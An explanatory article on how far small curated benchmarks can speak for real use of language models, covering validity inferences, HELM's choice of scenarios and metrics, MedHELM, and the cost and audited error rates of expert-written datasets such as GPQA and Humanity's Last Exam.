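# Small curated benchmarks and the breadth of real use in language model evaluation

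## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment adds

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do and to compare models, and companies read the published scores when they choose a model for a product. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a benchmark dataset as "a curated selection of questions and answers" that gives an objective measure of performance. "Curated" means that people wrote or selected the questions, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, and checked the answers. Hundreds of millions of people then use the models for purposes that no list of questions covers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a representative set of examples has to serve as a proxy because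 nobody can test a system on every possible input or in every condition of use.

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Its staff compare the scores of two language models on a public benchmark of 1,000 questions about personal banking. One model scored 92% and the other 89%, so the bank buys the first. This is a sensible way to begin, since the benchmark tests question answering. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that question answering underlies chatbots, web search and personal assistants. But the score only measures how well the model answered those 1,000 questions, and the bank wants to know how well it will answer the questions its customers type in the future.

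### The parts of a test

Each of the 1,000 questions is an item: one question or task, with whatever a scorer needs to mark the answer. In the bank's benchmark an item might consist of a paragraph from a consumer guide to savings accounts, the question "What does a saver lose by closing this account early?" and the reference answer "90 days' interest". The metric is the rule that turns the model's answer into a number. Exact match, a common and strict metric, gives 1 if the answer agrees with the reference word for word and 0 if it does not, so "three months' interest" earns nothing. The score is the average over the items:

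$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a question with its paragraph, *f(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the model's answer, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the reference answer and *s* is the metric. For the bank's model, *n* is 1,000 and the sum is 920.

The items stand for a wider scenario, which is a test's representation of one use of a model. Liang and colleagues describe a scenario by its task, domain and language, and they divide the domain into the kind of text, the people behind it and the time it comes from. One of their examples is question answering over doctors' present-day clinical notes in English. The bank's benchmark is question answering over consumer guides to banking, also in English. If staff described the bank's intended uses in the same way, they would immediately notice some differences. Customers will ask about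 this bank's terms rather than a guide's. Some will write in Spanish, and some will need to report a stolen card instead of asking a question.

A suite is a collection of benchmarks that evaluators run together under common conditions, as Liang and colleagues do in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Evaluators have to decide which instructions to put before each question and whether to add worked examples, a step that Liang and colleagues call adaptation. Common conditions matter because a model may do better under one choice than under another.

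Deployment is the release of a model to users, with the product, tools and people around it. The bank will give its model a page of instructions, a search tool that fetches passages from the bank's terms and conditions, a chat window, and staff who take over when a customer asks for a person. The benchmark had none of these. In *Lecture 12* (2026), part of a course on training language models, Lambert treats a score as a property of the whole system that produced it, including the software, the time limits and the grader. On that view, the model the bank bought is one component of a system that nobody has tested yet.

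Testing on fixed datasets is older than language models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its modern form to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, needed to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. DARPA published data for one concrete problem and tested every system on further data that the builders had not seen. One dataset was enough as long as each system did one task, such as reading handwritten digits. As models became more general, the tests multiplied. Liang and colleagues describe the move from single datasets such as SQuAD (2016), a test of reading comprehension, to small collections such as SuperGLUE (2019) and large ones such as BIG-bench (2022). In Lambert's account, tests covered basic knowledge and chat style in 2022 and 2023, then mathematics, code and safety, then hard reasoning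 problems, and by 2026 whole pieces of professional work inside finished products.

### Three inferences from one number

To get from 92% to a bank with contented customers, the staff have to make three inferences:

1. From the items to the scenario: the model answered 92% of these questions, so it would answer about 92% of all questions of this kind.
2. From tested scenarios to untested ones: it copes with questions about banking guides, so it will cope with disputed payments, stolen cards and Spanish.
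3. From output to outcome: its answers are correct, so the customers who receive them will be better off.

People who examine students and doctors have worked with a similar list for years. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the version by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Kane begins a step earlier, with scoring, which means checking whether the mark for a single performance reflects what was good or bad about it. In the case of "three months' interest", it does not. The next steps are generalization from the marks to performance across everything the test is meant to sample, extrapolation from the test to real life, and the decision that someone bases on the result. Cook and Hatala warn that plenty of evidence for one step does not make up for missing evidence at another. For example, more evidence that scores are reliable does not show that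 the test has the right content.

That warning applies to the most obvious way to improve a benchmark, which is to add questions. More questions can strengthen the inference from the questions to the scenario, but they don't strengthen the other two inferences.

To see why they help at all, take a distinction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. In the notation above, generalized accuracy replaces the average over *n* items with an expected value over all the questions the scenario could contain:

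$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[s(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

The bank's model leads by three points on the fixed list, and that result is uncertain only because scores vary between runs. Its lead over the wider set of possible questions is less certain, because another 1,000 questions written by the same people might have suited the rival better. A larger sample would make the result depend less on which questions happened to be included.

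It does so only under three conditions, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Adding items helps to meet only the third. If the model met the benchmark's questions during training, which evaluators call contamination, more questions from the same source may be just as familiar to it. If the benchmark contains only questions whose answer sits in a single sentence of the paragraph, 10,000 more such questions still leave out the customer whose case depends on two clauses at once. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics in *Measuring what Matters*. An exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows its problems from the exam contains no awkward numbers, however many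 years of papers it includes. They add that a small set with good sampling can be a better measure than a large one.

### From the tested use to the others

The bank's usual argument is that the model scored well, so it must understand banking questions, and a model that understands banking questions will manage with customers. Nobody at the bank would say outright that questions about a consumer guide resemble a report of a stolen card, so the argument depends on whether the benchmark measured that understanding.

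Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as extroversion, that can't be observed directly. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, illustrate it with LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The games may measure how fast people complete puzzles very well, but the claim is about intelligence. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which can only be measured through proxies. Answering questions about consumer guides correctly is a criterion, while understanding banking questions, which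 is what the bank is paying for, is a construct.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why the same score can support several such descriptions. He draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits many rival generalizations, which agree on the cases so far but differ on the next one. The bank's 920 correct answers fit "understands banking questions", "finds the answer when someone supplies the right paragraph" and "recognizes the phrasing typical of consumer guides" equally well. These descriptions predict different results when a customer writes "you people took 40 quid off me again" and supplies no paragraph. More items of the old kind would not help the bank tell which description is true, because they would fit all three. The bank could instead test the same questions without the paragraph, or in the words of angry customers.

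A sound measure of an ability may still fail to carry over to other circumstances. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the test, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying all three before generalizing from a study. For the bank, the people differ because the benchmark relies on annotators at a desk, while the chatbot serves customers on a phone at a bus stop. The tasks differ as well, and so does the setting, since the benchmark's questions are separate while one message in a chat leads to another.

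Part of this problem is what statisticians call distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in the test and the inputs in use. It can exist on the day of launch or develop later, when the bank changes its fees or begins to attract older customers. Building the test from last year's letters and phone calls would help. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that in open-ended conversation, what a user types next may depend on the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the user's own choices, so past conversations do not by themselves determine what future ones will look like. A chatbot that answers curtly will get different second messages than one that asks what happened, so installing the chatbot would itself change the inputs the bank receives.

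### From a correct answer to a good result

Even if the model answers nearly every real customer correctly, some customers can still have poor outcomes. One might ask what it costs to close a savings account early, read "90 days' interest", assume this is a trivial sum and close the account a week before the term ends. Another might ask the wrong question and get a correct answer to it.

Cook and Hatala give a medical example of this gap, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. By 2016 doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening, because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer, screening leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes another problem, "temporal collapse", which means mistaking short-term or AI-assisted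 performance for lasting capability. A bank that hopes its chatbot will teach people to avoid overdraft fees would make this mistake if it measured only how well they did while using the chatbot.

Metrics that compare an answer with a reference cannot detect any of this, however many items there are, because the calculation does not include the customer. To detect it, the bank would have to observe customers.

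Reynolds's main point is that good evidence for each of two steps is not yet good evidence for the two in sequence, because the second study may not begin where the first ends. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers unsupervised. A benchmark shows that the model answers well from supplied paragraphs, and a trial at another bank shows that customers benefit when staff check a chatbot's drafts before sending them. Both findings may be sound, but even together they don't support unsupervised use. Reynolds's own example comes from law, where one study may test a bare model on questions with the text supplied and another may test research memos that lawyers have reviewed. Calling both "legal work" hides the difference between what they tested.

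### What a small curated set is good for

The curated set is still a useful instrument. Someone has checked its answers, which isn't true of most questions customers ask a bank. Anyone can run it again, and Kearns lists reproducible, verifiable results among the strengths of public benchmarks. It also takes comparatively few resources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every aim of evaluation and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or resources are short. Finally, its makers can choose which cases to include. Cook and Hatala value simulated patients in medical exams partly because an examiner can present a rare condition, or one where a mistake would hurt a real patient. Similarly, a bank can write fifty items about customers whom a fraudster is coaching over the phone, without waiting for such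 cases to occur.

Above all, a fixed set puts the same questions to every model. The bank's staff were choosing between two models, so they only needed the one that did better on the test to also do better on the website. That is a weaker requirement than needing 92% to be an accurate forecast. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, even calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. It adds that rankings become less stable when a suite combines very diverse tasks, and that differences in what models saw during training can disrupt them. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the better model is good enough to put in front of customers.

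Real use is broader than the curated set. It includes the Spanish speakers, the stolen cards and the purposes nobody at the bank thought of, all in their actual proportions. Some of these purposes could not have been listed in advance because, as Liang and colleagues observe, people do not conceive of certain tasks until a technology can perform them. But customer conversations have no reference answers, so the bank has to pay someone to judge the replies, and its two candidate models would never face quite the same customers. The records also become available only after the bank has launched the chatbot. Before launch, the bank can only widen the test, and somebody must write and check questions for every added use. Bean and colleagues describe representativeness as a trade-off between completeness and cost, in which the test's makers must decide which kinds of generalization to test and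 which to assume.

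## Choosing which uses to test: how HELM did it

A bank that wants a chatbot can quickly list its intended uses, but someone testing a general-purpose language model has to draw up a list of possible uses before deciding which to leave out. Liang and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) described in detail how they did this for HELM in 2022. Newer models have long since replaced the 30 they tested, but anyone who builds a broad test still faces the same choices.

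Before HELM, developers mostly picked their own tests. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. On average, published results for a model covered only 17.9% of the scenarios that became HELM's core, and HELM raised this to 96%. Liang and colleagues also prompted every model the same way, normally with five worked examples before the question. The format of the prompt can greatly affect a score. OPT, a model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, when each possible answer was in a separate prompt. When the options appeared together, as in an exam, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing.

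### Drawing the map

Earlier suites were collections of existing datasets. Liang and colleagues first mapped possible uses by task, domain and language, then looked for datasets.

The HELM researchers saw no way to derive a list of tasks from first principles, so they started from the tracks, or subject areas, that the Association for Computational Linguistics uses to sort papers at its annual conference. They listed the standard tasks for each track of the 2022 meeting. For the summarization track, these were summarization and sentence compression. They listed none for the "NLP Applications" track because it had no standard tasks. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as standard was partly subjective, and that the tasks researchers study may not be the ones that matter most to society or the economy. The uses that OpenAI was then suggesting to its customers looked quite different from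 the tasks on the list.

HELM divides domains by kind of text, people and time. It leaves out where people wrote the text and how they produced it, for example by typing or speaking, although it notes that both might be relevant. The world has more than 6,000 languages, and some with tens of millions of speakers have almost no datasets. HELM tested only English because most of the models were built for English.

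Liang and colleagues wanted a small set of tasks that covered the range of uses, and they preferred tasks that users encounter directly. They wanted the set to be small partly because every test costs money and partly because too many results are hard to read. They first removed tasks that an English text model could not reasonably do, such as captioning images or translating. Then they removed those they judged users would not encounter directly, such as parsing sentences. Five tasks remained, and the team added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many less common uses.

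| Task | Core scenarios | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Web searches, stories, conversations, exams, common-sense puzzles |
| Information retrieval (ranking passages by relevance) | 2 | Web pages |
| Summarization | 2 | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Comments on news sites |
| Miscellaneous text classification | 1 | Eleven practical sorting tasks |

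HELM's careful selection of uses lacked what would soon be the most important one, interactive dialogue, which Liang and colleagues left for a separate study. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month HELM appeared, and chat soon became the usual way to use a language model.

### Covering each axis separately

Ideally, Liang and colleagues write, they would have tested every combination of task and domain. Some arithmetic shows why they did not. Suppose a modest map has 6 tasks, 10 genres of text, 5 groups of speakers, 4 periods and 10 languages. The number of combinations, or cells, is

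$$6 \times 10 \times 5 \times 4 \times 10 = 12{,}000$$

At 1,000 items per cell, the test would need 12 million items. Many cells would also have no existing data to draw on, since few if any datasets contain, for example, text by elderly speakers.

Liang and colleagues therefore aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages independently, which takes far fewer datasets than covering every combination. Every dataset has a task, a genre, a group of speakers, a period and a language, so ten well-chosen datasets could include every value of each at least once, though they would cover only ten of the 12,000 combinations.

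To say anything about the empty cells, a reader has to assume that performance in a cell follows from performance on its separate features. The simplest version of this assumption is that the effects add up:

$$S \approx \mu + a_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{genre}} + c_{\text{group}} + d_{\text{period}} + e_{\text{language}}$$

Here *S* is the model's score in a cell, *μ* is a baseline, and each other term is the amount one feature adds or subtracts. Even if this formula were exactly true, ten datasets would be too few to work out the terms. It has 31 independent unknowns (1 + 5 + 9 + 4 + 3 + 9), so solving for them takes at least 31 datasets.

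Covering each feature separately also fails whenever two features interact, as when a model handles Spanish well and legal text well but does badly on Spanish contracts. Liang and colleagues give the example of toxicity detection on text by marginalized groups. An evaluator may particularly want to test this combination, but separate coverage can miss it. A compromise would be to include every pair of values at least once, but on this map that takes at least 100 datasets, because ten genres and ten languages already make 100 pairs.

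HELM's handling of dialect is an example of separate coverage. The suite includes tweets in African American English, but models only have to predict the text. OPT, the most accurate model on these tweets, needed 1.506 bits per byte for tweets in White English and 2.114 for those in African American English, where a lower number means better prediction. For question answering, HELM tests the dialect only with standard questions in which software swapped some of the words. A bank could conclude from these results that models predict the dialect less well, but it could not tell how often they would misunderstand a customer who writes in it.

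Some datasets had labels that made it possible to see differences hidden by the overall score. In the toxicity test, for example, comments have labels for the groups they mention. Anthropic's model classified 61.0% of all comments correctly, but 62.8% of those that mention Christians and 54.7% of those that mention Muslims.

### Seven metrics and a limited budget

Liang and colleagues also had to choose what to measure in each scenario. They collected candidates from the topic lists of AI conferences and kept those that an outsider can measure by sending prompts to a model, without knowing how it was built or where it will be used. This left seven: accuracy, calibration (whether answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They excluded user experience because it depends on the people and circumstances around the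 model.

Pairing 16 scenarios with seven metrics gives 112 combinations, of which Liang and colleagues measured 98. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, in which the model writes no text of its own. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two sets of news summaries. For example, the researchers doubted that automatic changes to the wording would give a valid measure of robustness on these sets.

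Measuring several properties on the same items can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in accuracy alone. To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues made small changes to each item, such as misspellings, and counted the item as correct only if the model got every version right. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy on questions about books and film scripts, at 72.6%, but its robust accuracy was 38.9%.

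Besides the 16 core scenarios, HELM has 26 targeted ones, which isolate a skill or a risk instead of representing a use. They test linguistic understanding, knowledge, reasoning, reproduction of copyrighted text, disinformation, social bias and toxic output. Of the 42 scenarios in total, 21 were new to mainstream language model evaluation.

To make this breadth feasible, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 items from a dataset instead of its full test set. They also drew only three random sets of worked examples, and warn that some differences between models may therefore not be statistically significant. They still could not run every OpenAI model on everything they had planned, and the commercial models alone cost $38,001 to query. They gave each planned run a priority from 1 to 4 and ran all models on priorities 1 and 2. A run could cover only part of a dataset, so they could give the full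 set of news-site comments a low priority and the comments aimed at nonbinary people a high one.

HELM suggests that later evaluators treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which one picks the objects with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. The tests would be the objects and their cost would be the weight. HELM also notes that a test's priority depends on which other tests are chosen. For example, a second set of news summaries is worth less once the first is included. This makes the problem harder than the textbook version, where each object has a fixed value.

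### When one dataset stands for a task

Companies use sentiment analysis to sort product reviews, social media posts and financial text. HELM tests it only on film reviews from IMDB. Liang and colleagues had the engineering capacity for only one dataset, and they chose this one because it came with a contrast set, which consists of reviews that people had rewritten to change the correct label. The dataset labels reviews negative if they gave the film 4 out of 10 or less and positive if they gave it 7 or more. It leaves out the lukewarm reviews in between, so the test has no equivalent of the lukewarm messages that many bank customers write.

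GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University, had the highest accuracy on the film reviews. Automatic changes such as typos lowered its score by only 1.7 points, but on the reviews with human-written counterparts it fell from 95.6% to 86.9%. Unlike typos, the rewrites change a review's meaning, so the model has to change its answer to be right. A much smaller OpenAI model had 52% accuracy on the film reviews and only 8.6% on this stricter test. A model that labelled every review positive would score similarly, getting about half the originals right but both reviews right in almost no pairs.

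If Liang and colleagues had picked a dataset without a contrast set, sentiment analysis would have looked nearly solved. But the contrast set contains only film reviews, so it can't show how GLM-130B would do on complaints to a bank.

The miscellaneous category is broader and uses RAFT, a collection of 11 text classification tasks that people had a practical reason to do, including spotting unfair terms of service and reports of drug side effects. Model rankings varied widely from task to task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate model across HELM's core scenarios, scored 40.8% on deciding which papers belong in a systematic review, while GLM-130B scored 97.5%. An evaluator who tested text classification with this task alone would have concluded that text-davinci-002 was nearly useless for it.

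Liang and colleagues say that this result pulled down the model's RAFT average, which was 66.7% against 85.8% for GLM-130B. But if the 11 tasks count equally, matching GLM-130B on that one task would have added only about five points, so most of the gap must come from the other tasks. The 97.5% also needs some caution, because several models got exactly that score, as would happen if nearly all the papers had the same label and the models always gave it.

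### Declared gaps and hidden ones

Liang and colleagues list what HELM lacks. They name clinical, financial, educational and customer service text, all from areas where companies were already using language technology. They also list differences among speakers in age, social class, caste and whether English is their native language, as well as new uses such as writing advertising copy, stories and emails.

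Customer service is on the list even though one of the RAFT tasks consists of customer messages to a bank. One reads "Why am I getting declines when trying to make a purchase online?" The model has to put the message into one of 77 categories, in this case "declined transfer", but doesn't have to help the customer. The task could help a bank judge how well a model would route messages to the right department, but it is only one of 11 parts of one scenario.

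In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) criticizes AI evaluation in general and gives a reason to think that no list of uses can be long enough. People can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a poem in Latin, and nobody can know in advance whether a new combination will produce an unsafe response. The number of samples needed for a given level of coverage also rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding one axis with five values, such as the reason for writing, would expand the map from 12,000 cells to 60,000.

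Burden sees the purpose of evaluation as predicting how a system will behave after the test, and he recommends measuring capabilities instead of adding up scores. For a system that solves mazes, the usual result would be the percentage of test mazes it solved. A capability result might be the largest maze it can solve reliably. This also helps predict how it will do on mazes outside the test, and it does not change when the test contains more easy ones. The drawback, he acknowledges, is that evaluators need to understand what makes an item difficult. This is much easier to state for a maze than for an angry letter about an overdraft.

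HELM's procedure does not solve this problem, but Liang and colleagues argue for acknowledging it by publishing the map with the test, so that readers can see which parts are empty. For example, a bank that reads that HELM has no customer service scenario knows it must run its own test, while a high average alone might lead it to think it already has evidence. But declaring a gap doesn't show how a model would perform there, and the map can only show gaps along the axes it has. HELM's map has no axis for speech, so a bank would not learn from it that transcripts of phone calls also need testing.

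BIG-bench, a large collection from the same year, became broad by inviting researchers anywhere to contribute tasks. Liang and colleagues count 208 datasets in it, against HELM's 42 scenarios. Open contribution can bring in ideas that a small team would never have had, but the result depends on what contributors find interesting or easy to build. Without a list of possible uses to check against, it is hard to say what the 208 datasets leave out. HELM's tasks also reflect researchers' choices, since the list came from a research conference, and neither suite began by counting what users do.

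### Later HELM projects

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" with continual additions, and it grew into a set of software tools and public leaderboards. Its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, describes a framework for running many benchmarks, including newer ones such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, on models from different companies. By mid-2026 the documentation also referred readers to a "Maintenance Mode Policy". Software developers generally say a project is in maintenance mode when they keep it working but add little to it.

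Some later leaderboards address gaps in the 2022 list. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* extended the tests to Arabic, again with at most 1,000 randomly chosen items from each subset. It includes a translation of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in the original HELM, but Arabic customer service remains untested. The evaluators also switched off extended reasoning where they could and excluded models that always use it, so the scores may understate what an Arabic speaker would get from the same model with reasoning switched on.

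*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a suite for medicine, changed who chooses the uses to test. It starts from the observation that models score about 99% on questions from medical licensing exams, while hospitals want help with notes, messages, scheduling and billing. It cites a review which found that about 64% of healthcare evaluations dealt only with exams and diagnosis, and that only 5% used real patient records.

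They worked with a clinician to arrange the tasks from that review into 5 categories, 21 subcategories and 98 tasks. They then surveyed 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians put 96.7% of the subcategories into the intended categories and rated the list 4.21 out of 5 for completeness. Their 107 comments led to a final version with 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. The 96.7% agreement shows that the labels are clear to clinicians. The completeness rating is better evidence about coverage, but it is still the clinicians' opinion of a list they were shown. The survey also did not establish how often each task comes up in a hospital.

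The 35 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories of the taxonomy, which Bedi and colleagues describe as complete coverage, but most of the 121 tasks cannot have a benchmark of their own. Fifteen subcategories have only one benchmark, and Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about those areas.

Testing a wider range of uses revealed differences between kinds of task that exam scores had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes, between 0.76 and 0.89 on communicating with patients, and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Three language models graded the free-text answers from 1 to 5, while tasks such as assigning billing codes have a fixed answer key. A score of 0.8 under one method may not represent the same performance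 as 0.8 under the other.

The number of benchmarks in each category affects the ranking as well. Every benchmark has equal weight in the overall average, so clinical decision support, with ten, counts twice as much as administration, with five. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average, largely because of its results in decision support, but DeepSeek R1 won more of the head-to-head comparisons. A hospital looking for help with billing would learn more from the administrative results than from either overall measure.

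Bedi and colleagues found no benchmark datasets for routine work such as scheduling and sorting referrals, so they created new ones with Stanford's hospital system. Of the 35 benchmarks, 13 are new, and 12 of those use patient records. The researchers have withheld 14 of the datasets to protect patients and keep the items out of training data, so other hospitals cannot run the full suite.

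## Building the dataset: what expert-written questions cost

MedHELM needed some newly written questions, and a bank that wants to test a model on customer service would probably have to write some of its own too. Good questions are expensive because an expert has to write each one, other people have to check it, and many drafts fail the check.

Suppose the bank pays former call-centre staff $50 for each of 400 questions, and pays two of their colleagues $25 each to check every question. It spends another $10,000 on recruiting, instructions and a final audit. Half the questions turn out to be ambiguous, trivial or wrong. The cost of each usable item is

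$$c = \frac{Nw + Rv + A}{K}$$

where *N* is the number of questions written, *w* is the price of writing one, *R* is the number of checks, *v* is the price of a check, *A* is the spending that doesn't depend on the number of questions, and *K* is the number kept. For the bank, this comes to $50,000 divided by 200, or $250 per item. If every question had survived, it would have been $125.

### The stages of curation

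The cost of recruiting experts and having them write questions depends largely on the subject, because far fewer people can write a question in algebraic geometry than one about overdraft fees. The writer also has to supply an answer that other experts will accept and, for a multiple-choice test, plausible wrong options.

Next, a checker who has not seen the answer tries the question. If the checker's answer differs from the writer's, one of them has made a mistake or the question has two readings, and finding out which takes more paid time. Makers discard the questions they can't repair, which raises the cost of each question they keep.

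Grading open-ended answers requires a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. If a customer reports a stolen card, the bank's rubric might award five points for telling them to freeze it and deduct ten for asking for the PIN. Writing the rubric can easily take longer than writing the customer's message, and the checkers have to agree on every criterion.

Auditors later look for mistakes that the first checkers missed. Benchmark makers may also keep some questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Secret questions cost as much to write as public ones, and outsiders can't check them for errors.

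### Four datasets

*The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* (Wolfe) describes how 61 experts built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection of expert questions, usually called HLE. OpenAI built the other two datasets in the table. In SWE-bench Verified (2024), models must fix real faults in open-source software, and HealthBench (2025) consists of conversations about health.

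| Dataset | Experts | Candidate items | Items kept | Known cost per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 546 | 198 | About 5.5 hours of checking by non-specialists |
| HLE | Nearly 1,000 | 13,000 reviewed | 2,500 public | $200 in prizes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93 | 1,699 | 500 | About 10 reviews |
| HealthBench | 262 | Unknown | 5,000 | Nearly 10 rubric criteria |

Six people worked on each GPQA question. The writer explained why the right answer was right and the others wrong. A second expert in the field answered the question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three experts from other fields tried to answer it with full web access, spending nearly 40 minutes each on average. The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the questions on which the second and third experts both agreed with the answer and at most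 one of the three from other fields got it right.

The outsiders alone spent nearly two hours on each question, or about 1,090 hours on all 546. Divided among the 198 Diamond questions, that is 5.5 hours each, or $550 at an assumed $100 an hour, not counting pay for the writer and the two specialists. But the outsiders were there to show that the questions were difficult. A bank doesn't need questions that people from other professions can't answer, so it could skip this stage.

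Contributors to HLE could earn a share of $500,000 in prizes and credit as authors. A question went to human reviewers only if leading language models failed to answer it correctly. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The prize money comes to $200 per public question, but this leaves out the reviewers, the organizers and the unpaid work on rejected questions. If each of the 13,000 questions had taken just one hour to write, at the same assumed rate of $100 an hour, the writing would have cost $1.3 million, or $520 per public question.

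Phan and colleagues saved money on checking by not requiring reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Checking each of the 13,000 questions once for five minutes would take about 1,080 hours, roughly the time GPQA's non-expert validators spent on 546 questions.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from an older benchmark drawn from open-source projects, so OpenAI paid developers to check tasks rather than write them. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a valid repair. After these 5,097 reviews, 500 tasks remained. OpenAI's figures do not include the developers' hours or pay, but if each review took half an hour at $100 an hour, the cost would be about $510 per task kept.

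HealthBench shows how much work open-ended answers add. Its physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for the 5,000 conversations. HealthBench also doesn't report hours or pay, and the cost per conversation depends heavily on how long physicians take to write and agree on each criterion.

### What later audits found

Even expensive questions contain many mistakes. Phan and colleagues reported audits in which experts disagreed with HLE's answers 15.4% of the time, and about 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar rate for physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Those 99 were exact-answer questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so they may not represent the rest. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal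 fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would get no credit.

The largest audit of HLE is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Teams of experts, with help from language models, accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a score, and "uncertain" often meant that the auditors lacked the expertise to decide, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of HLE was wrong.

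The change in scores gives a better idea of how many errors mattered. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text questions, and by 38 points on those where the auditors had changed the problem or the answer. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about a quarter of the set (9.95 ÷ 38.04 = 0.26). The same calculation gives nearly the same fraction for most of the other models. These figures call for some caution because the auditors used models' answers to find suspicious items and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced those decisions, some of the increase in scores would come from the audit method.

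HLE's first filter probably increased the share of questions with wrong reference answers. A model will nearly always be marked wrong on such a question, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose 5 out of 100 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19 sound ones and 5 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21% before human review.

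HLE's makers have revised it more than once. Phan and colleagues first released 3,000 questions. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build HLE, says it later removed some questions and replaced some of those with others from a backup pool. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, but gives no error rate for it. If all 1,000 came from the earlier 2,500-question version, the prize money alone would come to $500 per question kept.

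FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had an even higher error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Professional mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but most were secret, so few people could check them. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) writes that the audit began after OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark and could see many of the problems, found more mistakes than expected. Epoch used two language models to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one.

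The older MMLU exam had a much lower error rate overall. Wolfe cites an audit of 5,700 of its questions that estimated the rate at 6.49%. But the auditors flagged 57% of the virology questions. After they removed the faulty questions, one model moved from 16th place to first in that subject.

### Paying for each run

A finished dataset also costs money each time someone tests a model on it. For HELM, Liang and colleagues spent $38,001 on commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time on open ones. If a GPU hour cost $2, the total would be about $77,000, or about $2,600 for each of the 30 models, mostly for short answers to short questions.

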